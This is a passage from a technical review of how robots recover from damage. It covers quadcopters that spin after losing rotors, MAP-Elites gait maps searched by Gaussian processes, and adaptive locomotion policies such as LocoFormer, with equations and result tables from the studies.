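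They chose ρ = 0.5, for which the equations predict a yaw rate of 18.9 radians per second, or three turns per second, about an axis leaning by roughly 17 degrees. The drone's centre moves in a circle of radius 8 millimetres. If ρ is above 2, the drone spins in the opposite direction. The equations show that the drone must spin, but how fast and in which direction depends on ρ, which is a design choice.

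The controller can still steer the spinning drone to a chosen position, but it can't control which way the drone faces. It varies the thrusts to tilt the spin axis, and the drone moves in the direction of the tilt. Mueller and D'Andrea used the rank test to show that this tilt remains controllable.

They compared the predictions with real flights:

| Rotors lost | Predicted yaw rate (rad/s) | Measured yaw rate (rad/s) | Outcome |
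|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.9 | 13.7 | Held position, moved 1 metre sideways and landed softly |
| Two opposite | 30.1 | 27.1 | Flew, but about 2.4 metres from the intended height |
| Three | 33.0 | – | Needed 5.4 newtons from a rotor that could produce 3.8 |

The predicted kind of motion was right in both cases, but the predicted yaw rates were about 38% and 11% too high. Mueller and D'Andrea attribute the height error to the rotors producing less thrust when the body spins fast. For three lost rotors, the equations correctly rule out a steady hover with these motors, so Mueller and D'Andrea tested that case only in a simulation with twice the maximum thrust.

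According to Lu and van Kampen, another group proposed switching off the rotor opposite the failed one, which leads to the two-rotor spin. *Path Planning and Controlled Crash Landing of a Quadcopter* (Hedayatpour, Mehrandezh and Janabi-Sharifi, 2018) proposed mounting the rotors at a slight angle so that the spin after a failure would reduce the power the rotors need.

A drone may fail to reach a steady spin even when one exists. It may already be upside down and tumbling when its controller responds to the failure, and the remaining rotors can't directly brake rotation about every axis. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (Sun, Baert and colleagues, 2020) presents a controller that limits the rotation the rotors can't directly brake. In one simulation, a drone that started almost upside down recovered in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 2 seconds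 without the limit. A real drone using the controller also recovered after someone tossed it into the air. A forecast therefore needs the drone's state at the time of the failure as well as its equations of motion.

### Did a trained policy find the same spin?

Mueller and D'Andrea designed their controller by hand. In *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Arasanipalai, Agrawal and Ghose (2020) instead trained three policies in simulation, one each for drones with four, three and two working rotors. A separate network detects a failure and switches to the right policy. The network took 0.75 seconds on average to detect the first failure and about 4 seconds for the second.

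The policies did make the damaged drones spin, but much more slowly. The yaw rate was about 1 radian per second with one rotor lost and 1.2 with two. Arasanipalai and colleagues present this as an improvement on Mueller and D'Andrea's flights.

They expected the spin, citing Mueller and D'Andrea's analysis and writing that a non-zero yaw rate "has to be enforced". However, nothing in the training they describe enforces it. The policy outputs rotor speeds, and the reward depends on the drone's distance from the target, its angular speed and its tilt. These terms are presumably penalties, in which case the reward slightly discouraged spinning. The drone spun because of the torque balance.

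The low speed, by contrast, is due in large part to the simulator, whose drag coefficient of 0.016 is nearly six times that of Mueller and D'Andrea's drone. The formula for two lost rotors gives about 4.1 radians per second, instead of 30, when it uses this drag coefficient, the simulated drone's mass of 0.4 kilograms, and Mueller and D'Andrea's value of κ.

Arasanipalai and colleagues also added a hand-built stabilizing controller to the simulator to prevent extreme movements during training. As they describe it, the simulator applies this controller's force and torque directly to the body, including a torque that opposes yaw. The working rotors don't have to produce this torque, so a real damaged drone might be unable to match it. The part that opposes the yaw rate would by itself reduce the predicted 4.1 to about 2.5. The spin therefore follows from the physics, but its low rate is poor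 evidence of how fast a real drone would spin.

The policies were also unreliable. From 500 random starts, the drone hit the ground in 24.2% of runs with one rotor lost and 36% with two, compared with 2% when all the rotors worked. Some starts were impossible to recover from, so these figures overstate the policies' errors. Still, a forecaster who knew only that a steady hover was possible could not have derived these rates.

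### When the reward changes the strategy

In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) simulated a drone with one failed propeller. They first rewarded the controller for keeping the drone's height and limiting its rotation, but the yaw rate kept rising instead of settling into a steady spin, and the drone couldn't hold its height.

They then rewarded only height when the drone was yawing slower than 10 radians per second, and only yaw rate when it was faster. The resulting controller works in pulses. When the drone spins too fast, the controller cuts the two main lifting rotors and runs the rotor opposite the failed one at full speed for five or six time steps. The spin slows and the drone loses height, which it then regains. This controller, which evaluated the possible actions at every step, kept the drone up for 3,000 seconds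 in simulation. A neural network that Habib and colleagues trained for the same task kept it hovering for about 170 seconds, roughly the full length of the network's training runs.

The difference from Mueller and D'Andrea's result probably comes from the model. Habib and colleagues leave out aerodynamic forces on the body, and the yaw torque they list has no drag term. With γ at zero, the formula r = κmg/γ gives no finite yaw rate, so the two-rotor spin would speed up forever. Someone who knew about the missing drag and the switch at 10 radians per second could have guessed that the simulation would produce pulses instead of a steady spin. A real drone has drag, so it may not need the pulses.

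*Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) tested a learned policy on a real drone by switching off its rotors in flight for one to three seconds and then letting the policy restart them. The drone recovered in all 13 trials, but the policy had all four rotors again during the recovery, so it didn't have to find a new way to fly.

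### Why legs are harder

Quadcopters suit this kind of prediction unusually well because they are close to a single rigid body with four forces, engineers can measure the important quantities on a test bench, and few steady motions are possible after a failure. Predicting the details still required knowing the thrust ratio, the drag and sometimes the reward.

The mathematics gives weaker guarantees for more complicated machines. Bouvier and Ornik's proof relies on linear equations, and they leave nonlinear systems to future work. A linear model of a jet is accurate only near one flight condition, and a fault may push the jet far from that condition.

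For a legged robot, the equations of motion change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Four feet give 16 combinations of contact, and there are more than a million possible sequences of five combinations. Feet can also slip, and the knees or body may touch the ground. If a calf motor fails, a physical model can rule out gaits that put too much weight on the limp leg, but many others may remain possible. The robot's policy, or the way it searches for a new one, determines which of these gaits it uses.

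## Robots that search for a new behaviour after damage

The designers of the best-documented robots that search for a new gait after damage fixed the possible behaviours, the score and the stopping rule beforehand. Experiments with these robots therefore also show how much of the outcome someone could have predicted.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

Early robots that recovered by trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of tests on the real machine. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that needed only 16, because it used them to learn what its body was like rather than to practise walking.

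The robot had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for 15 models of the body that would explain the readings. The models could differ in how the limbs were connected. Next, the program looked for the movement for which their predictions differed most, since the result would rule out many of the models, and the robot performed it. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate model, worked out in simulation how such a body could move forward, and sent the commands to the robot.

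The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its old model, but it could now change the size of each limb in that model. It inferred that one leg had become shorter and planned a new gait for the changed body.

Anyone could have inspected the model and watched the planned gait in simulation before the robot moved. The simulation was roughly right. When the intact robot carried out 30 planned gaits, it clearly tended to move forward, but the distances differed from the predictions. The researchers thought the likely causes of the mismatch were friction and symmetrical postures, from which a tiny difference can tip the robot either way. Disagreement among the models gave some warning of errors, but its rank correlation with the true error was only about 0.43.

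### Listing the gaits in advance

The next big step was to adapt without diagnosing the damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a long list of gaits before it was damaged and let it search that list afterwards.

Cully and colleagues defined each gait by 36 numbers, each of which can take 21 values. That allows more than 10⁴⁷ gaits, far too many to search on a damaged robot. They therefore sorted gaits by the share of time that each of the robot's six feet touches the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. Their behaviour-performance map is a table with one cell for each type. Each cell holds the fastest gait found of that type and its speed in a simulation of the intact robot.

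They filled the map with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

1. Simulate 400 random gaits and put each in the cell for its type.
2. Pick a gait from the map at random and copy it, giving each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. Simulate the copy for five seconds, recording how far the robot walks and how long each foot touches the ground.
4. Keep the copy if its cell is empty or contains a slower gait.
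5. Go back to step 2.

Cully and colleagues ran 40 million of these simulations for each map, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer. A finished map contained about 13,000 gaits, some of them strange, such as one in which the robot walked on its elbows.

The algorithm works well because a small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another type. After 20 million simulations, the gaits in the map averaged 0.22 metres per second. When the researchers generated the same number of gaits at random and kept the best of each type, the average was 0.06 metres per second.

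### Correcting the list after the damage

When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it starts trying gaits from the map. After each trial, it corrects its predictions for the gait it tried and for similar ones. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs and which attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. Here the model estimates how wrong the map is. After t trials, the predicted speed of gait x is

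μₜ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

P(x) is the speed in the map. For the gaits tried so far, m lists the measured speeds and p lists the speeds in the map. The vector k contains the similarity of x to each tried gait. The matrix K contains the similarities of the tried gaits to each other, with 0.001 added on the diagonal for measurement noise. If d is the distance between two gaits in the six-dimensional space of foot contacts, their similarity is

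(1 + a + a²/3)e⁻ᵃ, where a = √5 d/0.4

This is 1 for gaits with identical foot contacts and falls towards 0 as they become more different.

Suppose the robot has lost its third leg, and the map contains three gaits that differ only in how much they use that leg. The robot tries gait A. The map predicted 0.40 metres per second, but the robot reaches only 0.10, so the error is −0.30. After this single trial, the correction to each gait's predicted speed is almost exactly the error multiplied by that gait's similarity to A.

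| Gait | Third leg on the ground | Speed in the map (m/s) | Similarity to A | Corrected prediction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% of the time | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 50% | 0.38 | 0.754 | 0.154 |
| C | Never | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.28 |

Gait C was the slowest of the three in the map, but it now has the highest predicted speed. The robot reached this ranking without detecting that the leg is missing. It found only that one gait was slow, and it lowered its predictions most for the gaits that resemble that one.

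The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ + 0.05σ, where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. For a gait unlike any tried so far, σ is close to 1, so uncertainty adds at most about 0.05 to its score. In the example, the robot tries C next. Cully and colleagues kept the weight on σ small because the simulations had already explored the possible gaits widely.

The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best prediction for any gait in the map. After the first trial, the robot's best speed is 0.10 and the best prediction is 0.28. The search continues because 90% of 0.28 is about 0.25. If the robot then reaches 0.26 with gait C, none of the three gaits has a higher prediction and the search ends. The threshold falls as the predictions fall, so a damaged robot can accept a speed that would have been much too slow for an intact one. Cully and colleagues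 also set a limit of 20 trials, which the robot reached in only 2 of the 240 main runs.

### How well the robots recovered

Those 240 runs covered six conditions, with five runs per condition for each of eight independently made maps. For comparison, the researchers also tested a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after the search (m/s) | Middle 90% of runs |
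|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 |

With one leg missing, the robot walked about five times as fast after searching for a new gait as it did with the hand-designed gait, and about two-thirds as fast as the intact robot did after its own search. Across the four conditions with an unrepaired leg, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds.

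The method also worked on an eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues tested 14 kinds of damage, such as joints that were stuck or had a constant offset, with 15 runs for each. In 12 cases, the arm came within 5 centimetres of the centre of the bin in every run. In the other two, it did so in 60% and 80% of runs. The researchers explain that the map did not contain the positions needed after these two kinds of damage because they were too different from the usual ones.

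### What someone with the map could have foreseen

Someone with the map could have predicted the robot's first trial exactly. All the uncertainties are equal at the start, so the robot always begins with the gait that was fastest in simulation. The later choices are not random either, so the same person could use the speeds measured so far to calculate the next trial and whether the search would stop. They would not know in advance how fast the damaged robot would walk with each gait.

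The original map is a poor guide to the damaged robot's speed. Cully and colleagues show how the predictions changed after the robot lost its middle left leg. The map had large areas of high predicted speed, and most of them disappeared during the search because the gaits didn't work on the damaged body. A forecaster who relied on the highest speed in the original map would have been far too optimistic.

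Good gaits remained among those that use the missing leg least, although there were some elsewhere too. Knowing that a gait makes little use of the missing leg still leaves many possible strategies, because the map has up to 6,250 cells in which a given foot touches the ground 0% or 25% of the time, and these differ in what the other five legs do. A forecast that the robot would rely on its other legs would have been reasonable, but it would not have identified a particular gait.

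Having the list also narrows the range of likely speeds. In simulations with one leg removed, Cully and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, giving each 17 trials. Their method reached a median of 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits from the list at random and keeping the best reached 0.21, while searching the 36 numbers directly, without the list, reached at most 0.04. Most of the recovery therefore came from having a varied list of good gaits, and a forecaster who knows the robot has one can expect it to walk again without knowing much about the search.

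The speed also seems easier to predict than the gait. The researchers made other maps in simulation that sorted gaits by different features, such as energy use or the tilt of the body. After 17 trials, the median speed with each of these maps was within 17% of the original. When they chose the six features at random, the median was only about 4% lower. Maps sorted in such different ways probably lead to different gaits, so someone without the robot's own map could have predicted its speed fairly well but been wrong about its gait.

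The map lists commands, labelled with what the intact robot does when it follows them. A damaged robot that receives the same commands may lean, drag its body or put its weight on different feet. The map is therefore not a full list of the damaged robot's possible strategies, because the motions that the commands will produce are not known in advance.

A simulation of the damaged robot can fill part of this gap. At the speed Cully and colleagues reached when making their maps, simulating all 13,000 gaits on a body with a particular leg missing would take about seven minutes, and the results could also be checked for hazards. One could then run the whole search in simulation, though the prediction would still depend on how well the simulator matches the real robot. In their tests, the simulated robot reached 0.26 metres per second and the real one 0.21, which gives a rough idea of the difference.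 The two speeds are not strictly comparable, because the simulated figure covers the loss of each leg in turn and the real robot usually stopped after fewer trials.

The score counts only distance walked in the intended direction, so there is no reason to expect a gentle gait. The trials can also have side effects, since the robot may stumble several times before it finds a gait that works. The median was eight trials, so in a typical run most of the gaits the robot tried just after the damage were ones it did not keep.

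### A list learned without a simulator

A physical robot can also learn its repertoire without a simulation. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged Unitree A1 learn 4,096 skills from five hours of its own movement. The robot was rewarded for moving forward steadily, and a separate constraint kept it upright. It also learned which features to use to tell skills apart. After damage, it searched the repertoire with Cully and colleagues' method.

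The researchers compared the large repertoire with two alternatives, a robot that had learned one way of walking and a robot that had learned eight. The large repertoire gave the best results for 5 of 9 kinds of simulated damage and 3 of 5 kinds of real damage, though with only two runs for each real case. It did better after damage to an upper leg joint, but the robot with eight ways of walking did better when whole legs failed in simulation. That robot's training had required every way of walking to be nearly as good as the best one, whereas training for the large repertoire put more weight on variety.

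So a longer list doesn't guarantee a better recovery. Skills learned on the real robot already work there, so a forecaster doesn't have to allow for a gap between simulator and robot while the robot is intact. But a neural network produces the features that define these skills, and those features may be much harder to interpret than the share of time a foot spends on the ground.

### Recovering on the way to a target

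Cully and colleagues' robot had to start each trial from the same state. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret (2016), in *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery*, point out that this forces the robot to learn before it does its task, whereas an injured animal can learn to walk again on its way back to the nest. They propose predicting where each behaviour takes the robot instead of how well it does on one task, so that the robot can use the same predictions for any target.

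*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) develops this into a method that takes obstacles into account. Before the damage, MAP-Elites produces a repertoire of about 1,500 actions for a six-legged robot. Each action is three seconds of walking, stored with a record of where it takes the intact robot. After the damage, Gaussian processes correct these records to predict where each action will take the damaged robot. A planner then simulates many sequences of actions, picks the most promising sequence and has the robot carry out the first action in it. The robot measures where it ended up, updates its predictions and plans again.

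The measure of recovery was how many actions the robot needed to reach each target. If an intact robot needs 8 and a damaged one needs 10, the damaged robot has recovered 80% of its ability. In simulations with three kinds of damage, on flat and rough ground, the robot recovered between 52% and 80% of its ability. The lowest figure was for a robot on rough ground with one leg shortened and another missing.

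Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues ran MAP-Elites twice with the same settings to obtain two repertoires. With a shortened back leg on flat ground, the robot recovered 75% of its ability with one repertoire and 61% with the other. With a shortened middle leg, it recovered about 78% with either. Knowing the robot, the damage and the method was therefore not always enough to predict performance, because performance also depended on the repertoire the robot had.

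The researchers also tested a real robot whose right middle leg they had removed, with five runs in each of two arenas. They compared their method with the same planner using the original, uncorrected predictions:

| Arena | Actions per target, corrected predictions | Actions per target, uncorrected predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No central obstacle | 13 | 28 |
| Central obstacle | 18 | 25 |

The robot without corrections also tended to get stuck on the obstacle. The comparison shows fairly directly how much worse a robot performs when it relies on predictions made for an intact robot. Damage accounts for only part of this effect, because the corrections also make up for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

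The exact course of such a recovery is harder to predict than that of Cully and colleagues' search. Each action starts where the last one ended, so an early error affects every later action. The planner also samples sequences at random, so two runs from the same position may differ. But the planner penalizes collisions, which gives the forecaster some reason to expect the robot to avoid obstacles it knows about.

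The robot can still use only actions found for its intact body. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues think better actions very likely exist for the damaged body.

### Whether a good trial lasts

A gait can do well in a short trial and then fail. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied this in simulations of a six-legged robot that had a leg cut off, had the lower part of a leg broken off, or had a leg locked in place. (Kim also lists work from 2020 to 2023 on how large a repertoire should be, how to choose among several, and how to organize them in layers.)

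Kim first had damaged robots repeat each candidate gait for 12 seconds, and trained a model to predict the results from the damage and the gait. Tests on damage conditions left out of the training give an unusually clear picture of what is predictable:

| What the model predicted | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| How much of the time the robot stays upright | 0.88 |
| Quality of the gait at the end | 0.65 |
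| Whether quality holds up over time | 0.38 |

Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 77% for whether the robot would stay up, 42% for how well it would walk and 15% for whether its walking would deteriorate. These results are for one simulated robot with a small set of gaits, and a real robot would probably be less predictable.

Even so, the predictions were useful. Kim's method chooses gaits cautiously, subtracting part of the uncertainty from its estimates instead of adding it as Cully and colleagues do. In 108 test cases, it ended with a very poor gait 28 percentage points less often than a simpler search modelled on theirs. In a smaller comparison, removing the caution made the results worse. The benefit of predicting long-term performance was less clear.

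Sometimes the best guess is that the old gait will still work tolerably. Robots that kept their original gait scored about 0.42 with a locked leg, but only 0.10 with a missing or broken one, on a scale where 1 matches an intact robot. Kim's method found a better final gait for robots with a locked leg, but the average quality over the whole recovery was slightly lower than with no search, although that difference could be due to chance.

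### Computing a gait for known damage

If the robot knows what it has lost, it can do all its searching in simulation. Farghdani and Chhabra (2025) take this approach in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*. They return to the 2006 method, but assume that the damage is known and that a damaged leg has either come off completely or the robot can hold it out of the way.

Their method first sets the order in which the legs move. An intact six-legged robot lifts three legs at a time. If it loses one, it lifts two pairs in turn and then the last leg alone. If it loses two, it lifts one leg at a time. These rules keep at least three feet on the ground. Anyone who knows which legs are missing can predict this part of the strategy by hand.

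The method then adjusts 14 numbers, which set the resting position of each foot and the length and height of the steps. It starts with 30 random candidates and improves them over 60 generations, combining good ones and keeping a new candidate if it does at least as well as the one it replaces. Each candidate walks for ten seconds in a simulation of the damaged robot and receives the score

F = y² / (1 + x² + 10ψ² + 100Δφ² + 100Δθ²)

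Here y is the distance walked forward, x is the sideways drift, ψ is the final change of heading, and Δφ and Δθ measure how far the body rocks from side to side and from front to back. Cully and colleagues' score would not penalize a fast gait for shaking the robot violently, but this one would penalize it heavily. So even before seeing any results, the forecaster can expect a fairly steady gait.

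Farghdani and Chhabra report these results for ten seconds of walking:

| Missing legs | Old gait | New gait |
|---|---|---|
| One front leg | Fell over | 69.5 cm forward, turned 4° |
| One middle leg | 26.6 cm forward, turned 64° | 66.9 cm forward, turned 13° |
| Both middle legs | 1.5 cm forward, turned 2° | 52.7 cm forward, turned 6° |
| One front leg and the opposite back leg | Fell over | 28.1 cm forward, turned 20° |

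The whole process takes less than an hour. The rules cover 15 cases (the loss of any one leg, or of any two on opposite sides), so a designer could compute a gait for every case in less than a day, before the robot is used. A new run after the damage might still produce a different gait, because the search is random. In ten runs for each kind of damage, the scores settled after about 30 generations, but gaits with similar scores can place the feet differently.

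The real robot walked forward with little drift, as intended, but it covered slightly less ground and turned more than the simulation predicted. Farghdani and Chhabra attribute these differences to a simplified model of friction, motors reaching their limits, play in the leg joints and an off-centre weight. They give no overall figure for the gap. Both errors made the robot do worse than predicted, so a forecaster should treat the simulated result as optimistic. A limp leg that drags along the ground would break one of the method's assumptions, and the gap could be much larger.

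## Trained policies that adjust while running

A robot that searches a behaviour-performance map after damage tries out gaits one at a time. A policy with memory can adjust while the robot keeps moving, without a separate search or any change to its parameters. Its new behaviour depends on what it learned in training, so a forecaster needs to know which bodies the training covered and how quickly the policy can identify the robot's current body.

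### How fixed parameters can produce new behaviour

A policy trained on one healthy robot can rely on that robot's particular weight and motors. When a policy is trained on thousands of different robots, no single way of walking suits them all. To get a high reward on each, it has to infer from recent experience what body it is controlling and move accordingly. Training encodes how to do both in the policy's parameters, which stay fixed while it runs.

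Evidence of a fault comes from comparing commands with results. If the policy tells a knee to bend by half a radian, a healthy knee gets close to that angle, a weak one gets part of the way, and a jammed one doesn't move. A single reading can mislead, because a foot caught on a step would also hold the knee back. With a longer memory, the policy can distinguish problems that look alike at first, since a caught foot soon comes free but a jammed knee doesn't.

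The method also applies to tasks other than walking. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, describes RopeFormer, which stores its actions and their results over several attempts with an unfamiliar rope and uses this history to adjust how it rotates and whips the rope.

### LocoFormer's training and memory

For LocoFormer, Liu and colleagues generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. They varied the joints and their order, the weight and its distribution, the motor gains and the joint limits. They did not copy any commercial robot exactly.

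Earlier walking controllers typically had a memory of a few hundred milliseconds. LocoFormer uses a transformer, a type of neural network that can process a sequence of past observations. It divides its experience into segments and keeps some internal results from the previous segment. With six layers and 128-step segments, it can use information from up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second. It has direct access to at most about the last five seconds, and older information reaches it through the layers.

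LocoFormer can also learn from falls. In training, each episode consists of several trials with the same body, and the policy keeps its memory when a fall ends a trial. Training maximizes

J = E[Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) R(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here i is the trial number, t is the step number within a trial, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the total number of steps in all earlier trials. Because later trials also count, an early fall can be worthwhile if it reveals something about the body. In practice, Liu and colleagues let the policy run as many trials as would fit in a random amount of time, then gave it a final trial.

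LocoFormer was tested in simulation on ten robots it had not trained on, each in 1,000 settings with rough ground. The score, from 0 to 1, is the robot's average progress towards a random goal.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, starting immediately | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, trained in the same setting | 0.37 |
| Transformer told the body plan, with a memory of 64 steps | 0.78 |
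| Policy trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |

A recurrent network carries a running summary of the past from step to step. Its low score suggests that the type of network matters but doesn't isolate the effect of a longer memory. The policy that was given its body plan differs from LocoFormer in both its memory and the information it receives. It did well on ordinary four-legged robots, scoring 0.93 on the Unitree A1 and 0.99 on Spot, but scored 0.07 on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints. LocoFormer scored 0.87 on TRON1, and 0.96 after five seconds of practice.

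Another test gives cleaner evidence about the effect of experience, because Liu and colleagues varied only how long LocoFormer had to adapt. With the range of random variation doubled, more time to adapt helped all four types of robot stay up longer in the six-second runs that followed.

Liu and colleagues also recorded the average output of one layer of the network for four humanoid robots. The outputs were similar during the first second and formed separate clusters by the fifth. Someone with access to the network might be able to tell when it has adapted to a particular body, but the researchers did not test whether the clusters predict how the robot will move.

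### LocoFormer on damaged robots

The tests on real robots more closely resemble the removals that a forecaster wants to predict. Training had included strong disturbances during runs, so the policy had already experienced sudden changes, but several of the damaged bodies were new to it.

In one test, Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking Go2 by overriding its commands with a fixed angle. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. Its training had included no three-legged robots. A wheeled robot dog also stayed balanced and kept moving with one or two locked legs.

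The robot that began to walk when its wheels were disabled went back to rolling when they worked again. Its policy had been trained on both walking and wheeled robots. The return to rolling was also fairly predictable, because the reward penalized torque and rolling takes less energy than walking.

The most drastic test removed the lower part of all four legs, along with four motorized joints. Training had not included such a body. The robot stepped on the spot at first, but after 7 to 8 seconds it began to swing its thighs widely and moved forwards. (A figure caption gives the delay as "tens of seconds".) Geometry could have suggested the wide swings, because a leg of length l that swings by an angle θ to each side covers 2l sin θ. If the cut halves the leg, a swing of 15 degrees has to grow to about 31 degrees to cover the same distance. This calculation doesn't indicate how long the robot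 would take to find the new gait.

Liu and colleagues also ran a two-legged robot with no ankle motors and a single point of support. It fell in the first trial and walked steadily in the third, even when someone pushed it or added weight. The ankle motors were missing from the start, so the test shows learning from falls rather than recovery from a sudden loss. In another test, they put a robot on stilts, which made its legs longer relative to its body than any in training. The robot took a few unsteady steps, then walked normally.

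Liu and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each test or how often the robot failed, so the results show only that such recoveries are possible.

### When training includes the fault

Other studies compare policies under faults that resemble those in training. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In each simulated run, one random joint lost some or all of its power at a random moment. They compared policies given only the current observation with policies also given one, two, four or six earlier ones. Adding one earlier observation, from 0.02 seconds before, helped most, and adding more helped little.

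LocoFormer took seconds to adjust to bodies it hadn't been trained on. The robots and faults differ, so this can't be compared directly with Kyon, but recognizing one of 12 familiar faults probably takes less evidence than working out an unfamiliar body. Each of Kyon's observations also includes the previous command and the error in each joint's position, so even a single observation contains some evidence of a fault.

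*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks for estimation and control, while LocoFormer uses one network for both. The first network estimates the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk from the last 0.4 seconds. The second uses these estimates to control the legs. Training varied both joint range and trunk weight.

Li and colleagues tested their system in simulation across a range of joint limits and trunk weights. It performed nearly as well as a policy that received the true values, and that policy did much worse when it was given the values for a normal Go2. A policy that turned recent history directly into actions generally did worse than their system. That policy seems to have had the same short history as their system, so this result is weak evidence about LocoFormer, which has a much longer memory.

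They then tested a real Go2, with ten trials for each condition:

| Change to the robot | Successes with adaptation | Successes without |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 8 | 2 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 kg load | 7 | 3 |
| 5 kg load | 5 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call the leg "locked", although its joints could still move a little. Successes fell from 8 to 3, which shows that adaptation helps much less when the restriction is severe.

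This design makes forecasting easier because the estimates are in physical units. Before any damage occurs, someone could feed the second network a range of estimates in simulation and watch the resulting gaits. The forecast would be less reliable for damage that the estimates cannot describe. For example, no estimate covers a missing foot, so the first network would have to represent it as some combination of joint limits and trunk weight.

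Training on faults can help even when a policy has almost no memory. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to control a simulated Unitree Go1 using only the current state and the previous command. The study weakened or disabled two motors at a time, using 44 of the 66 possible pairs in training and the other 22 in the tests. It compared five networks of similar size, training each three times. The table shows the average rewards for two of them, a plain network and one whose structure represents the robot's joints, limbs and body.

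| Training | Test | Plain network | Structured network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 33.9 | 32.6 |
| Healthy | Weakened | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Weakened | Weakened | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| Weakened | Healthy | 24.9 | 27.2 |

The plain network did better than the structured one after training with healthy motors, but worse after training with weakened motors. Performance on a healthy robot is therefore a poor guide to which design will cope better with faults once both have trained on them. In tests with weakened motors, the structured network's robot stayed up in 94% of runs when the network had trained on faults, compared with 60% when it had not.

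This training also raised the plain network's error in following the commanded speed on a healthy robot, from about 0.05 to 0.31 metres per second. One likely reason is that a policy with so little memory can't easily detect whether its motors are weak, so it moves cautiously all the time.

### Distance from the training bodies

It seems natural to expect worse performance the more a body differs from those in training. Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MorFiC*, put a number on this difference. They describe each robot by 11 quantities, made up of the masses of its parts and the limits of its joints. After putting these on a common scale, they define the distance between two robots as

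d = ‖m₁ − m₂‖ / √11

where m₁ and m₂ are the two lists of numbers. They trained a policy on variations of the Go2 with trunks of 3.3 to 6.9 kg, then tested it in simulation on other four-legged robots, with a commanded speed of 2 metres per second.

| Robot | Trunk mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 4.8 | 2.06 | 55% |
| A1 | 6.0 | 2.14 | 52% |
| Mini Cheetah | 3.3 | 1.39 | 42% |
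| AlienGo | 11.6 | 1.98 | 100% |
| ANYmal C | 18.2 | 0.25 | 97% |
| B1 | 29.5 | 0.22 | 100% |

The two heaviest robots hardly moved, as one would expect from their distance. They almost always stayed upright, but Mishra and colleagues rightly count hardly moving as failure. An operator can correctly forecast that a robot will not fall and still not know whether it will do its job.

For the other robots, distance from the training range predicts performance less well. AlienGo lies outside the range on 9 of the 11 quantities and Mini Cheetah on only 4, yet AlienGo was faster and stayed up more often. Widening the training range to include much heavier robots didn't get B1 walking, and it slowed the robots that had walked well.

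This measure also fails to detect some removals. A dead calf motor changes neither the masses nor the joint limits, so the measure would put the damaged robot at distance zero from the healthy one. A useful measure would at least have to include what each motor can do.

*Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (Spraggett, 2025) shows how much the choice of training bodies matters. Spraggett trained policies to get simulated humanoid robots back on their feet after a fall. The seven robots were 0.48 to 0.81 metres tall and weighed 2.8 to 7.9 kg, and the policy received no information about which one it controlled. Each policy was trained on six robots and tested on the seventh, with ten training runs for each combination and 100 falls per run. The policies succeeded 72% of the time on the Wolfgang robot, but only 17 to 42% on each of the other six.

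Size does not explain the difference, since three of the six robots with low success rates were within the range of heights and weights used in training. Spraggett suggests that features such as long arms or a high centre of mass make it harder to transfer the policy to some robots.

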